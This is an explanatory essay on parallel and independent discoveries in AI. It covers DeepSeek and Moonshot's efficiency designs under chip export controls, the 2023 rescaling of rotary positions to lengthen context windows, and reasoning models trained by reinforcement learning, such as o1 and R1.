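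These companies should not be counted as separate discoverers of the mixture of experts, which would otherwise be one of the largest multiples in AI. They had a published method to follow, and DeepSeek's V3 report cites Shazeer's paper, GShard and the Switch Transformer. The reports about GPT-4 added little to what rivals could already read, because GLaM had shown that the technique worked in a very large language model. The reports may have encouraged Mistral, but it could have built Mixtral without them.

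The seven earlier papers are better evidence that another group would have made the technique work if Google had not published. Several groups already had the basic idea, and the incentive to make it work grew as models became more expensive. They would still have had to solve the hardware problems themselves.

### DeepSeek's savings in V2 and V3

The US government began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs. Nvidia had made the H800 for Chinese customers, with slower links between chips, and could legally export it until the US tightened the rules in October 2023.

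DeepSeek uses many small experts, which makes better use of limited arithmetic. Choosing 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations. Cutting each expert into four and choosing 8 of the resulting 64 takes the same arithmetic but allows 4.4 billion combinations. A shared expert, which handles every token, can learn what all tokens need, so the others don't each have to. In January 2024 DeepSeek reported that a 16-billion-weight model of this kind matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with about 40% of the computation. DeepSeek-V2, released that May, had 236 billion weights and used 21 billion for each token. Training it took 42.5% fewer GPU-hours per token than DeepSeek's previous large model, which used all of its 67 billion weights for every token.

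V2 also introduced multi-head latent attention, which saves memory. To generate each new token, a model's attention layers use two vectors for every earlier token, called a key and a value. The KV cache holds these vectors in GPU memory and grows with the length of the text. V3 has 128 attention heads per layer, each of which picks out different information, and storing keys and values for all of them would take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 instead stores a compressed vector of 512 numbers, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values, and 64 numbers for the token's position. At two bytes per number, the cache for a text of 100,000 tokens takes 7 gigabytes instead of 400.

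Few developers would have used 400 gigabytes. In 2023 Google had published grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. With eight groups per layer, the same text would take 25 gigabytes. CIW's *DeepSeek and the Reluctant Disruptor* puts the memory use of DeepSeek's method at 5–13% of that of conventional methods. For V3, the figure is about 2% if the comparison is with the 400 gigabytes, or 28% if it is with the 25 gigabytes.

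V3 added a new way to keep the experts equally busy. Shazeer's penalty can make a model worse if it is too strong, because it competes with the goal of predicting text. DeepSeek mostly replaced it with a bias that the router adds to each expert's score when choosing among them. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. An expert with a score of 0.60 and a bias of −0.05 would lose its place to one with a score of 0.57 and no bias. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, and each chosen expert's share of the output still depends on the original scores. This reduces idle time on the chips with less harm to quality. DeepSeek reports better results than with the penalty alone, and it never had to discard tokens because an expert was full, but it doesn't report how much chip time the change saved.

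Slow links between machines also constrained the design. Data moved at 160 gigabytes per second between the eight GPUs in one machine but at only 50 between machines, so V3's router sends each token to at most four machines. Communication took about as long as calculation, so DeepSeek wrote software that did both at once, which avoided most of the delay.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory for those numbers and in theory doubles the speed. One unusually large value can force a coarse scale on all the others, which then lose most of their precision, so DeepSeek gave each small block of values its own scale. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, so DeepSeek's software regularly moved the partial sums to more precise circuits. In trials on two smaller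 models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of its value with 16-bit numbers.

V3's full training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The V3 report notes that this figure excludes all earlier research and experiments. Synthesis AI's *Large Reasoning Models* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on equipment and other capital.

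### DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3

Even when each token's keys and values are compressed, the model still has to compare every new token with all the earlier ones. In 2025 DeepSeek added sparse attention, in which a small scoring network selects the earlier tokens the model attends to. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a further step, merging runs of tokens into single entries. Some layers merge short runs and attend only to the highest-scoring entries, while others merge much longer runs and attend to all the entries. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed.

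V4-Pro, the larger version, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion at a time. With a million tokens of text, it needs 27% of the arithmetic per new token and 10% of the KV cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a smaller model in which several layers share one cache of 4-bit numbers. The model's main cache takes up 890 bytes per token, 1/437 as much as in DeepSeek's first model, so a million tokens take up 0.9 gigabytes instead of 389.

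Moonshot reduced attention's memory use in a different way. Its Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) compresses all earlier tokens into a fixed-size block of numbers. For each new token, the layer looks up the value the block holds for that token's key and writes in only the difference from the new value, while older information gradually fades. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a later model that uses KDA in three of every four attention layers, so only the other quarter need a cache that grows with each token.

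KDA refines Gated DeltaNet, a design by researchers at MIT and Nvidia that Alibaba used in its Qwen3-Next model. In Gated DeltaNet, each attention head forgets everything at a single rate, while KDA has a separate rate for each row of the block. When the AliceAI developers compared the two in models with 5 to 15 billion weights, the models with KDA scored about 2 to 6 percentage points higher in mathematics.

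Moonshot's main contribution to training was to scale up Muon, an optimizer, which is the rule that converts a model's errors into changes to its weights. Keller Jordan and colleagues in the United States published Muon in 2024 after using it to train small language models quickly. The proposed change to a matrix of weights is usually much stronger in some directions than in others. Muon makes these strengths roughly equal, so that 10 and 0.1, for example, both become about 1. Moonshot adapted the method to larger models in a 2025 paper, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, and reported that it needed about half the computation of AdamW, the usual optimizer, for the same result. DeepSeek then adopted Muon for V4.

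Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion at a time. The router picks 16 of 896 experts, a smaller fraction than in V3. Moonshot estimates that its new designs, training methods and data together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, Kimi K2, but does not say how much each contributed.

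K3 combines ideas from several companies. According to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model uses KDA along with a variant of Muon and a version of DeepSeek's latent attention. It also uses LatentMoE, which compresses a token's vector before sending it to the experts. This reduces the traffic between chips and the size of each expert. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3's LatentMoE essentially the same as the one in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nvidia had published the method in January 2026.

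One feature of V4 and K3 looks more like a parallel discovery. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that passes up through the network. V4 keeps several such totals and mixes them between layers, with a constraint that prevents the numbers from growing out of control. K3 lets each layer select from the outputs of earlier layers. Raschka compares the two designs and notes that K3's change, unlike its other new components, is not meant to improve efficiency. Broadly, both companies found a better way to pass information between layers, but the mechanisms differ, and V4's extends a method that other researchers had already published.

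Both companies' models were still less capable than the best American ones. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the frontier by three to six months on reasoning, and Moonshot acknowledged that K3 was weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether scarcity caused the designs

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the export controls on advanced chips. *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* quotes him and concludes that DeepSeek had to find more efficient methods. Some of V3's features fit the H800's weaknesses closely. For example, V3 limits each token to four machines, which a developer with faster links between machines would have had less reason to do.

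But DeepSeek was not short of chips when it started. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a report that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had acquired more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s by mid-2022, before the controls began. Only four other companies in China had that many. Liang has also traced latent attention to a young researcher's personal interest in how attention designs had evolved, which suggests that the idea did not come from a need to economize.

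In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's savings fit an existing trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. V3 came about a year after comparable American models and was, by his estimate, about a factor of two worse, so a cost one-eighth of theirs would have been normal. He put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". If it was $30 million, V3 would have cost $3.75 million on this trend. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million.

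The result depends heavily on the guess. Amodei mentions a 2020 estimate by his team that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. That rate implies a cost of about $8.9 million, and V3 cost less. He thought the current rate was much higher, partly because the older estimate left out hardware and engineering efficiency. He had an interest in the answer, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he argues in the essay for stronger export controls. He still credited DeepSeek with genuine innovations in the KV cache and in mixtures of experts. He denied that the controls were the main reason for these innovations, because DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, perhaps a third to a half as many as a major American AI company.

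DeepSeek may have been the first to find the designs used in V3, even if the model's cost was on trend. The trend consists of many such discoveries, and Amodei argues that every leading company keeps making them.

Earlier work by developers outside China gives a more direct test, because none of them faced export controls:

| Design at DeepSeek or Moonshot | Constraint it eases | Related earlier work |
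|---|---|---|
| Many small experts | arithmetic | Google's mixtures of experts, 2017–2021 |
| Multi-head latent attention | memory | Google's grouped-query attention, 2023 |
| Balancing without a penalty | idle chips | Meta's BASE layers, 2021 |
| 8-bit training | arithmetic and memory | Microsoft's FP8-LM, 2023 |
| Sparse attention | arithmetic | OpenAI's Sparse Transformer, 2019 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | memory | Gated DeltaNet, MIT and Nvidia, 2024 |
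| Muon for large models | arithmetic | Jordan and colleagues, 2024 |
| LatentMoE in K3 | traffic and memory | Nvidia, 2026 |

The related work is closer in some rows than in others. K3's LatentMoE is close to a direct adoption, whereas latent attention works quite differently from grouped-query attention. DeepSeek's V3 report claims to pioneer balancing without an auxiliary loss (a penalty like Shazeer's), but Meta's BASE layers, listed in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022), had already done this by giving every expert an equal number of tokens. DeepSeek's new contribution was the adjustable bias. The V3 report also notes that Nvidia's next generation of chips would support small-group scaling much like DeepSeek's, so hardware designers had reached a similar solution for 8-bit numbers.

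Companies with plenty of chips have good reason to look for savings too. Halving the cost of a $100 million training run saves $50 million, while halving the cost of V3's would have saved less than $3 million. Amodei says companies spend such savings on training better models. But a company with money can often buy more chips instead of waiting for its researchers to find a saving, an option that a company under export controls may not have.

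Chip scarcity therefore probably influenced which problems DeepSeek worked on and how hard it worked on them, and it explains some design features that suit a particular chip. It doesn't explain the general ideas well, because most of them closely resemble ideas developed where chips were not scarce. This can't be tested fairly, since we can't observe what the same researchers would have done with unlimited chips.

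The savings also did not make up for the shortage. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes minutes of a meeting in which Liang attributed all the differences between China and the US in talent, models and applications to computing power. DeepSeek had not confirmed that the minutes were genuine, but Moonshot's experience with K3 suggests that the shortage persisted. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts K3's price of $15 per million output tokens with that of R1, which had sold at a steep discount to its American rivals.

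Accounts differ on how scarce Moonshot's chips were. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US bars from sale to Chinese firms, and of using more of them in Thailand, probably for training. He also accused it of distilling an American model. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026). If Kratsios was right, K3 is weaker evidence of what a company can do with only the chips it may legally buy.

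### What unpublished work could hide

DeepSeek was the first to publish several of these designs, but other developers may have had them earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about how their best models work. Amodei left open whether American companies had already found DeepSeek's innovations, and he predicted that they would achieve similar savings through their own work rather than by copying.

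Prices are one of the few clues outsiders have to the techniques labs use internally. Amodei notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, outperformed it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. Anthropic must have cut its costs or accepted a lower profit, but it could have cut costs with a smaller model or newer chips, without anything like latent attention. DeepSeek was the first to release latent attention, but another lab may have developed it independently without publishing it.

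Publication helped others catch up. In November 2025 the researcher Nathan Lambert wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that many Chinese companies had needed only six months to come close to the best open models. Some had started work on large general models only after DeepSeek's success. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean newcomer's model that uses many published techniques. It has DeepSeek's latent attention and, like V3, 256 experts to choose from. Its developers also adopted another paper's method for filtering attention's output and drew on Moonshot's findings when choosing the number of attention heads.

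ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* reports that latent attention and the small-expert design cut the cost of running DeepSeek's models so much that they set off a price war among Chinese developers. Even if DeepSeek had kept these methods secret, rivals would have known from its prices that it had found a cheaper way to run a model or was selling at a loss, but not which of the two.

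## Longer context windows by rescaling rotary positions, 2023

In June 2023, a hobbyist and a team at Meta published the same method for letting a language model handle longer text than it was trained on. They published within days of each other, apparently independently. Both applied the method to Meta's LLaMA model. Meta had released LLaMA's weights to researchers that February, and they soon spread online. LLaMA's context window, the most text it could take in at once, was 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 English words.

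### Positions as angles

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a Transformer needs some way to mark where each token stands. LLaMA uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Jianlin Su and colleagues published in 2021. Each attention head compares a vector for the current token, called the query, with the keys of earlier tokens. RoPE first splits every query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair. For a token at position $m$, it turns pair $j$ by an angle of $m\theta_j$:

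$$\begin{pmatrix} x'_{2j} \\ x'_{2j+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos m\theta_j & -\sin m\theta_j \\ \sin m\theta_j & \cos m\theta_j \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_{2j} \\ x_{2j+1} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta_j = 10{,}000^{-2j/d}.$$

In LLaMA $d$ is 128, which makes 64 pairs. The first turns by one radian (57°) per token and completes a circle about every six tokens. The last needs about 54,000 tokens. Turning a query and a key by the same angle doesn't change how well they match, so the attention score depends only on the distance between the two tokens. For tokens at positions $m$ and $n$ it is

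$$a(m-n) = \sum_{j=0}^{d/2-1} \left[ A_j \cos((m-n)\theta_j) + B_j \sin((m-n)\theta_j) \right],$$

where $A_j$ and $B_j$ come from the unrotated query and key.

Such a model breaks down almost as soon as the text exceeds 2,048 tokens. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) measured this with perplexity in the Meta paper, *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*. A perplexity of 7 means the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. On a collection of books, the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion weights, had a perplexity of 7.2 with 2,048 tokens of text and over 1,000 with 4,096.

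Training constrains the sum of waves only at distances up to 2,048 tokens. When Chen and colleagues fitted a sum of this kind to random points within that range, the curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 there but could exceed 8,000 beyond it. In longer texts, the slow pairs also reach angles that did not occur in training. Over 2,048 tokens, 23 of the 64 pairs do not complete a circle, and the slowest turns by only 14°. By position 8,000, it has turned by 53°.

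### Squeezing the positions

The fix is to relabel the tokens so that every position falls inside the trained range. Call the trained window $L$ and the longer one $L'$. Multiplying all positions by a constant $c$ keeps them evenly spaced, and the end of the new window lands on the end of the old one if $cL' = L$. So $c = L/L'$, and the model uses

$$m' = m\,\frac{L}{L'}$$

in place of $m$. To go from 2,048 tokens to 8,192, it divides every position by four. It treats the token at position 8,000 as if it were at 2,000, and the next one as if it were at 2,000.25. Sines and cosines work just as well for fractions.

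Quarter steps never occurred in training either, but the waves are smooth, so the score at a fractional distance can't stray far from the scores at the neighboring whole numbers. Chen and colleagues proved a limit on how far it can stray, which is at least about 600 times smaller than the known limit on scores outside the trained range. Both are worst-case limits, so they explain why the method is stable but not how well it performs.

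A rescaled model still needs some fine-tuning. With 8,192 tokens of text, the smallest LLaMA had a perplexity of 16.1 straight after rescaling, 7.12 after 200 training steps and 6.95 after 1,000. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on long text without rescaling, its perplexity was still 7.69 after 10,000 steps. They also hid a five-digit number in pages of filler and asked for it at the end. After 200 steps, the rescaled model could find the number anywhere in the 8,192 tokens, while the other model could find it only within the last 2,560 even after 10,000 steps.

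Extending the window this way somewhat worsens performance on short text. Accuracy on a set of yes-or-no reading questions fell from 76.1% to 73.2% when the window was extended to 8,192 tokens, and to 64.7% at 32,768.

### Two weeks in June

The hobbyist, who went by kaiokendev, was fine-tuning LLaMA for a project called SuperHOT and wanted a longer context window. According to the blog post about the project, giving tokens random positions didn't help, nor did shifting all the positions along or letting each token attend only to its recent neighbors. A talk by Ofir Press, who had invented a different way of marking position, then suggested that models memorize the positions they train on instead of learning how distance works.

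Kaiokendev tried reusing positions the model had seen in training. Restarting from zero after 2,048 kept the text coherent well past 3,000 tokens. Giving each block of four neighboring tokens the same position worked better. The next version advanced the position by a quarter for each token, which took one line of code. Kaiokendev chose a quarter after noticing that OpenAI kept raising its context sizes by a factor of four.

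The post contains updates dated 23 and 25 June, and people on Reddit and GitHub were soon trying the method. Meta's paper was out by 27 June. Its four authors, including Yuandong Tian, who had built DarkForest, wrote in a paragraph on concurrent work, "Right before our release, we are informed with a concurrent blogpost", and linked to the Reddit and GitHub threads. The same day, kaiokendev added a note recommending the paper and admitting to being just as surprised.

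LMSYS Org may have been a third discoverer. On 29 June, it published *How Long Can Open-Source LLMs Truly Promise on Context Length?* (2023), which introduced LongChat, a LLaMA model with its positions divided by eight. The group wrote that it had been exploring longer contexts concurrently, but it referred readers to kaiokendev's blog for the reasoning. It is unclear from the post whether the group already had the idea or picked it up that week.

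### Changing the base instead

At the end of June a Reddit user called bloc97 pointed out a flaw in dividing all positions by the same number. The division slows the fastest pair from 57° per token to 14°, which makes neighboring tokens harder to tell apart, even though only the slow pairs need slowing. bloc97 proposed leaving the positions unchanged and increasing the base, which is the 10,000 in the formula for $\theta_j$.

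Write $b$ for the old base, $b'$ for the new one and $s = L'/L$ for the stretch. The first pair has $j = 0$, so it turns at one radian per token whatever the base. For the last pair $2j = d-2$, and it should slow down by the full factor $s$:

$$b'^{-(d-2)/d} = \frac{b^{-(d-2)/d}}{s} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b' = b\, s^{d/(d-2)}.$$

With $s = 4$ and $d = 128$, the base goes from 10,000 to about 40,900. bloc97 called this "NTK-aware" scaling, after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn. The theory implies that a network has trouble learning fine detail if its inputs contain no fast-changing components. bloc97 said that deriving the formula took a lunch break. The post also thanked the people behind SuperHOT, so this was an improvement on a published idea rather than another independent discovery.

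Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, refined the idea that August. Bowen Peng is bloc97. Changing the base slows the middle pairs by less than $s$, and some of them then turn past the angles they reached in training. Peng and colleagues therefore sorted the pairs by how many circles each completes within the trained window. They leave a pair alone if it completes more than 32, slow it by the full factor $s$ if it completes less than one, and blend the two rules in between. For a fourfold stretch of LLaMA, the number of tokens per full circle works out as follows:

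| Pair | Original | Linear interpolation | NTK-aware | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.3 | 25 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 17th | 63 | 251 | 89 | 63 |
| 33rd | 628 | 2,513 | 1,271 | 2,062 |
| 64th | 54,400 | 218,000 | 218,000 | 218,000 |

YaRN also multiplies every attention score by $(0.1 \ln s + 1)^2$, which concentrates attention on the best matches. For a sixteenfold stretch this comes to 1.63. Peng and colleagues found the formula by trial on several sizes of LLaMA. They then compared the methods on long mathematical documents, "by parts" being YaRN without this multiplier (lower perplexity is better):

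| Method | Fourfold stretch, untrained, 4,096 tokens | Fourfold stretch, untrained, 8,192 tokens | Sixteenfold stretch, 400 training steps, 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear interpolation | 6.39 | 6.18 | 3.57 |
| NTK-aware | 3.84 | over 10 | 8.49 |
| By parts | 4.03 | 4.11 | 2.81 |
| YaRN | 3.77 | 3.65 | 2.77 |

NTK-aware scaling easily beats linear interpolation in the first half of the extended context window but fails after that, so in practice people had to set the scale factor $s$ higher than the extension factor they wanted.

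Another Meta team had just done something similar. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) raised the base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and fine-tuned on sequences of 16,384 tokens. The models remained stable up to about 100,000 tokens. With the new base, the slowest pair turns by only 7° over 100,000 tokens, whereas with the old one it turned by 27° over 4,096, the context window of the Llama 2 models the team started from.

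Peng and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model reached a perplexity of 2.37 with 131,072 tokens of text, compared with 2.71 for the Code Llama model of the same size. By their count, extending their model took 384 GPU-hours, compared with 6,400 for Code Llama. The comparison somewhat favors YaRN, because Meta had trained Code Llama mainly on computer code.

### What became of the methods

These methods let developers lengthen context windows with little training, and open models' windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 2 million between April 2023 and February 2024, according to the survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025). But a model with a long window may not use it well. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) reports that models extended with minimal training, by Meta's method or YaRN, fail even a simple test of finding one fact in a long text.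 Peng and colleagues had reported over 99% on the hidden-number test at 128,000 tokens, but that test hides the number in meaningless filler, where it is easy to spot.

Developers kept the rescaling and added much more training on long documents. DeepSeek used YaRN to extend V3 from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, and OpenAI used it in the open models it released in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3, also from 2025, combines YaRN with a base of 1,000,000. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes RoPE as still a core component of modern Transformers. Sakana AI's *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* instead proposes removing positional embeddings after training, arguing that they help a model learn but later stop it from handling longer text.

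### How good the evidence is

Kaiokendev is very unlikely to have gotten the idea from Meta. The blog post was public first, and the evidence for this isn't only kaiokendev's own dates, since the Meta paper links to threads discussing the post. A private leak is still possible, because nobody can check the contacts of someone who uses a pseudonym. But a person who had been given the answer would have had little reason to work through all those failures, or to reach it by way of blocks of four.

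The computing required doesn't rule out that Meta copied the blog post. Peng and colleagues put the computing for Meta's 7-billion-weight model with a 16,384-token window at 640 GPU-hours, or five hours on the 128 GPUs Meta used. A well-equipped team could have repeated the basic experiment over a weekend. It would have had much more trouble finishing the rest of the paper that quickly, including a proof, a test on summarizing government reports, and models with up to 65 billion weights. The two projects also differed. The hobbyist trained a small add-on to LLaMA and stopped at 8,192 tokens, while Meta's team retrained all the weights, went up to 32,768 tokens and justified the method by the behavior of sums of waves. Outside researchers, including Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2023) in *Giraffe*, accepted the two as concurrent.

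This makes linear interpolation one of the best-supported cases of independent discovery in AI, largely because open communities left a public record of their work. A company's paper usually shows only the finished method and a release date. Blog posts that include failed attempts, and forum threads that other people link to, show roughly when an idea arose and where it came from.

Dates are much less useful for judging whether the larger base was discovered independently. Code Llama came out about two months after bloc97's post, and Meta researchers had already cited the same Reddit forum in June. Rozière and colleagues present their change as a variation on Chen's method, and they chose a base about 24 times larger than bloc97's formula gives for the fourfold context extension they trained with. They may well have found the technique themselves, but they also had plenty of time to read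 about it.

Even for linear interpolation, the two sides had a lot in common. Both started from RoPE, knew Press's work and cited a recent paper on extending LLaMA by a different method. Meta's team also knew that Google researchers had stretched position markers in image models by up to four times. Most importantly, both had LLaMA's weights. If Meta had not shared them, its own team could still have made the discovery, but kaiokendev would have had no LLaMA to test it on.

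Both also knew that longer windows were possible, because OpenAI was already offering a version of GPT-4 with a 32,000-token window and Anthropic was offering a Claude model with a 100,000-token window. Neither company has explained how it did this, so either or both companies may have been rescaling positions before anyone published the idea.

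## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, 2023–2025

OpenAI released the first version of o1 on 12 September 2024 and explained very little about how it had trained the model. Within six months DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google, Moonshot and Anthropic all had reasoning models. DeepSeek and Moonshot described theirs, R1 and K1.5, in detailed papers, so their methods can be compared. Both companies had seen o1, but it is hard to tell how much that helped them.

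### Rewarding answers that pass a check

To train a reasoning model, a developer starts with a pretrained language model and a collection of problems with known answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem. A program grades only the final result of each solution, not the reasoning before it. It compares the answer with the known one or, for a programming problem, runs the code on test cases. Training then makes the model more likely to write solutions like the ones that passed.

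DeepSeek's version of this is called GRPO, for group relative policy optimization. If the $G$ solutions to a problem earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of solution $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If the model writes four solutions and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct solution has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If all four are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. It therefore learns mostly from problems it solves some of the time.

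GRPO also limits how far the model can change at once. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of solution $i$ under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D,$$

where $D$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a correct solution with an advantage of 1 can contribute at most 1.2, so making it more than 20% likelier in one round gains nothing further.

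The usual algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, typically as large as the first, to estimate how well a solution is going. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of solutions to the same problem. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on competition mathematics at its usual setting, but almost as well after careful tuning. GRPO made training cheaper, but a company without it could still have built a reasoning model.

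### What rivals could read before o1

Most of this method was public by early 2024. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google published STaR, the "self-taught reasoner". A model writes out its reasoning for many questions, then developers fine-tune it on the attempts that end in the right answer and repeat the process. STaR trains only on successful attempts, whereas GRPO also makes failed ones less likely.

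Other researchers thought a model should get credit for each correct step. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual reasoning steps and trained a grading model on them. When this grader chose among many solutions to a competition problem, it picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a grader trained only on final answers. Lightman later worked on o1.

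*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, in February, seven months before o1, and used it to train a 7-billion-weight model that beat open models up to ten times its size at mathematics. In July, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which used reinforcement learning to write proofs that a computer can check. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with reinforcement learning like AlphaGo's as a "holy grail" for many leading labs.

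News of OpenAI's project also got out early. In November 2023 Reuters reported that a system called Q* could solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren, and that some people at OpenAI thought it might be a breakthrough. Outsiders guessed from the name that it combined Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, with the search method A*. In July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced anything, Reuters reported that the project had been renamed Strawberry. A Reuters source compared the approach to STaR, which gave anyone who believed the source a published paper to start from.

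### What OpenAI disclosed and withheld

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve o1's chain of thought. Two charts showed accuracy rising with more training and with more time spent on each question. Both plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation. The announcement also gave scores on the AIME, the school mathematics competition on which DeepSeek later tested R1-Zero. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems, and o1 solved 74%. o1's score rose to 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts per problem.

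OpenAI also published several of the model's chains of thought in full. Each was a single long text in which the model corrected its mistakes and tried another approach when one was not working.

In the announcement, OpenAI did not name the algorithm, explain what the reward was, give the model's size, or describe the training problems. Users of o1 saw only a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the rest, including "competitive advantage". Even so, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison could describe o1 as an extension of the "think step by step" prompts people had used since 2022.

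### How quickly the others followed

Moonshot reacted within about a month, updating its chatbot in October with a feature that it advertised as able to "think and reflect". Jiang's *Chinese unicorn Moonshot AI updates Kimi chatbot* likened the feature to o1. The advertising is little evidence of how Moonshot had trained the model, so the table starts with the first models that came closer to o1 in capability or training method.

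| Model | Developer | Release date | After o1's first release | After the Q* report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 days | 12 months |
| Tülu 3 | Allen Institute for AI | 21 November 2024 | 70 days | 12 months |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 days | 12 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 days | 13 months |
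| R1 and K1.5 | DeepSeek and Moonshot | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | 14 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 days | 15 months |

OpenAI released o1-preview in September, which solved 45% of the AIME problems, but kept the stronger o1 in-house until 5 December. Within 11 weeks of the September release, DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview had passed o1-preview on this test, solving about half the problems. DeepSeek's R1 later solved 79.8%, about the same as the December version of o1. R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI announced o1, but only 46 days after it released the full model.

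The Q* report gives the earliest possible internal date for o1, but using that date probably overstates OpenAI's lead, because Q* was then solving only school-level problems. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had tested a system that scored over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, though it could not establish whether this was Strawberry. In September, o1-preview scored 85.5% on MATH and o1 scored 94.8%. If the July system was an early o1, OpenAI had it six months before DeepSeek released R1. But DeepSeek had an internal R1 model by December 2024, when its V3 report described training on that model's outputs. OpenAI's internal lead was therefore probably between five months and a year.

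Tülu 3's developers replaced the usual learned reward model, which predicts what people will like, with a function that checks answers, and trained with PPO. They called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes the principle as common in reinforcement learning and cites a project that had already applied it to mathematics. This suggests that developers could arrive at the reward scheme from public work. Tülu 3 did not learn to reason at length as o1 did, however, which suggests that the scheme alone was not enough to produce that ability.

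### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion weights, but their AIME results did not meaningfully improve, because the models became repetitive as their answers grew longer. It achieved large gains only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion weights. As with chain-of-thought prompting, a team that tested the method only on small models could easily have concluded that it did not work.

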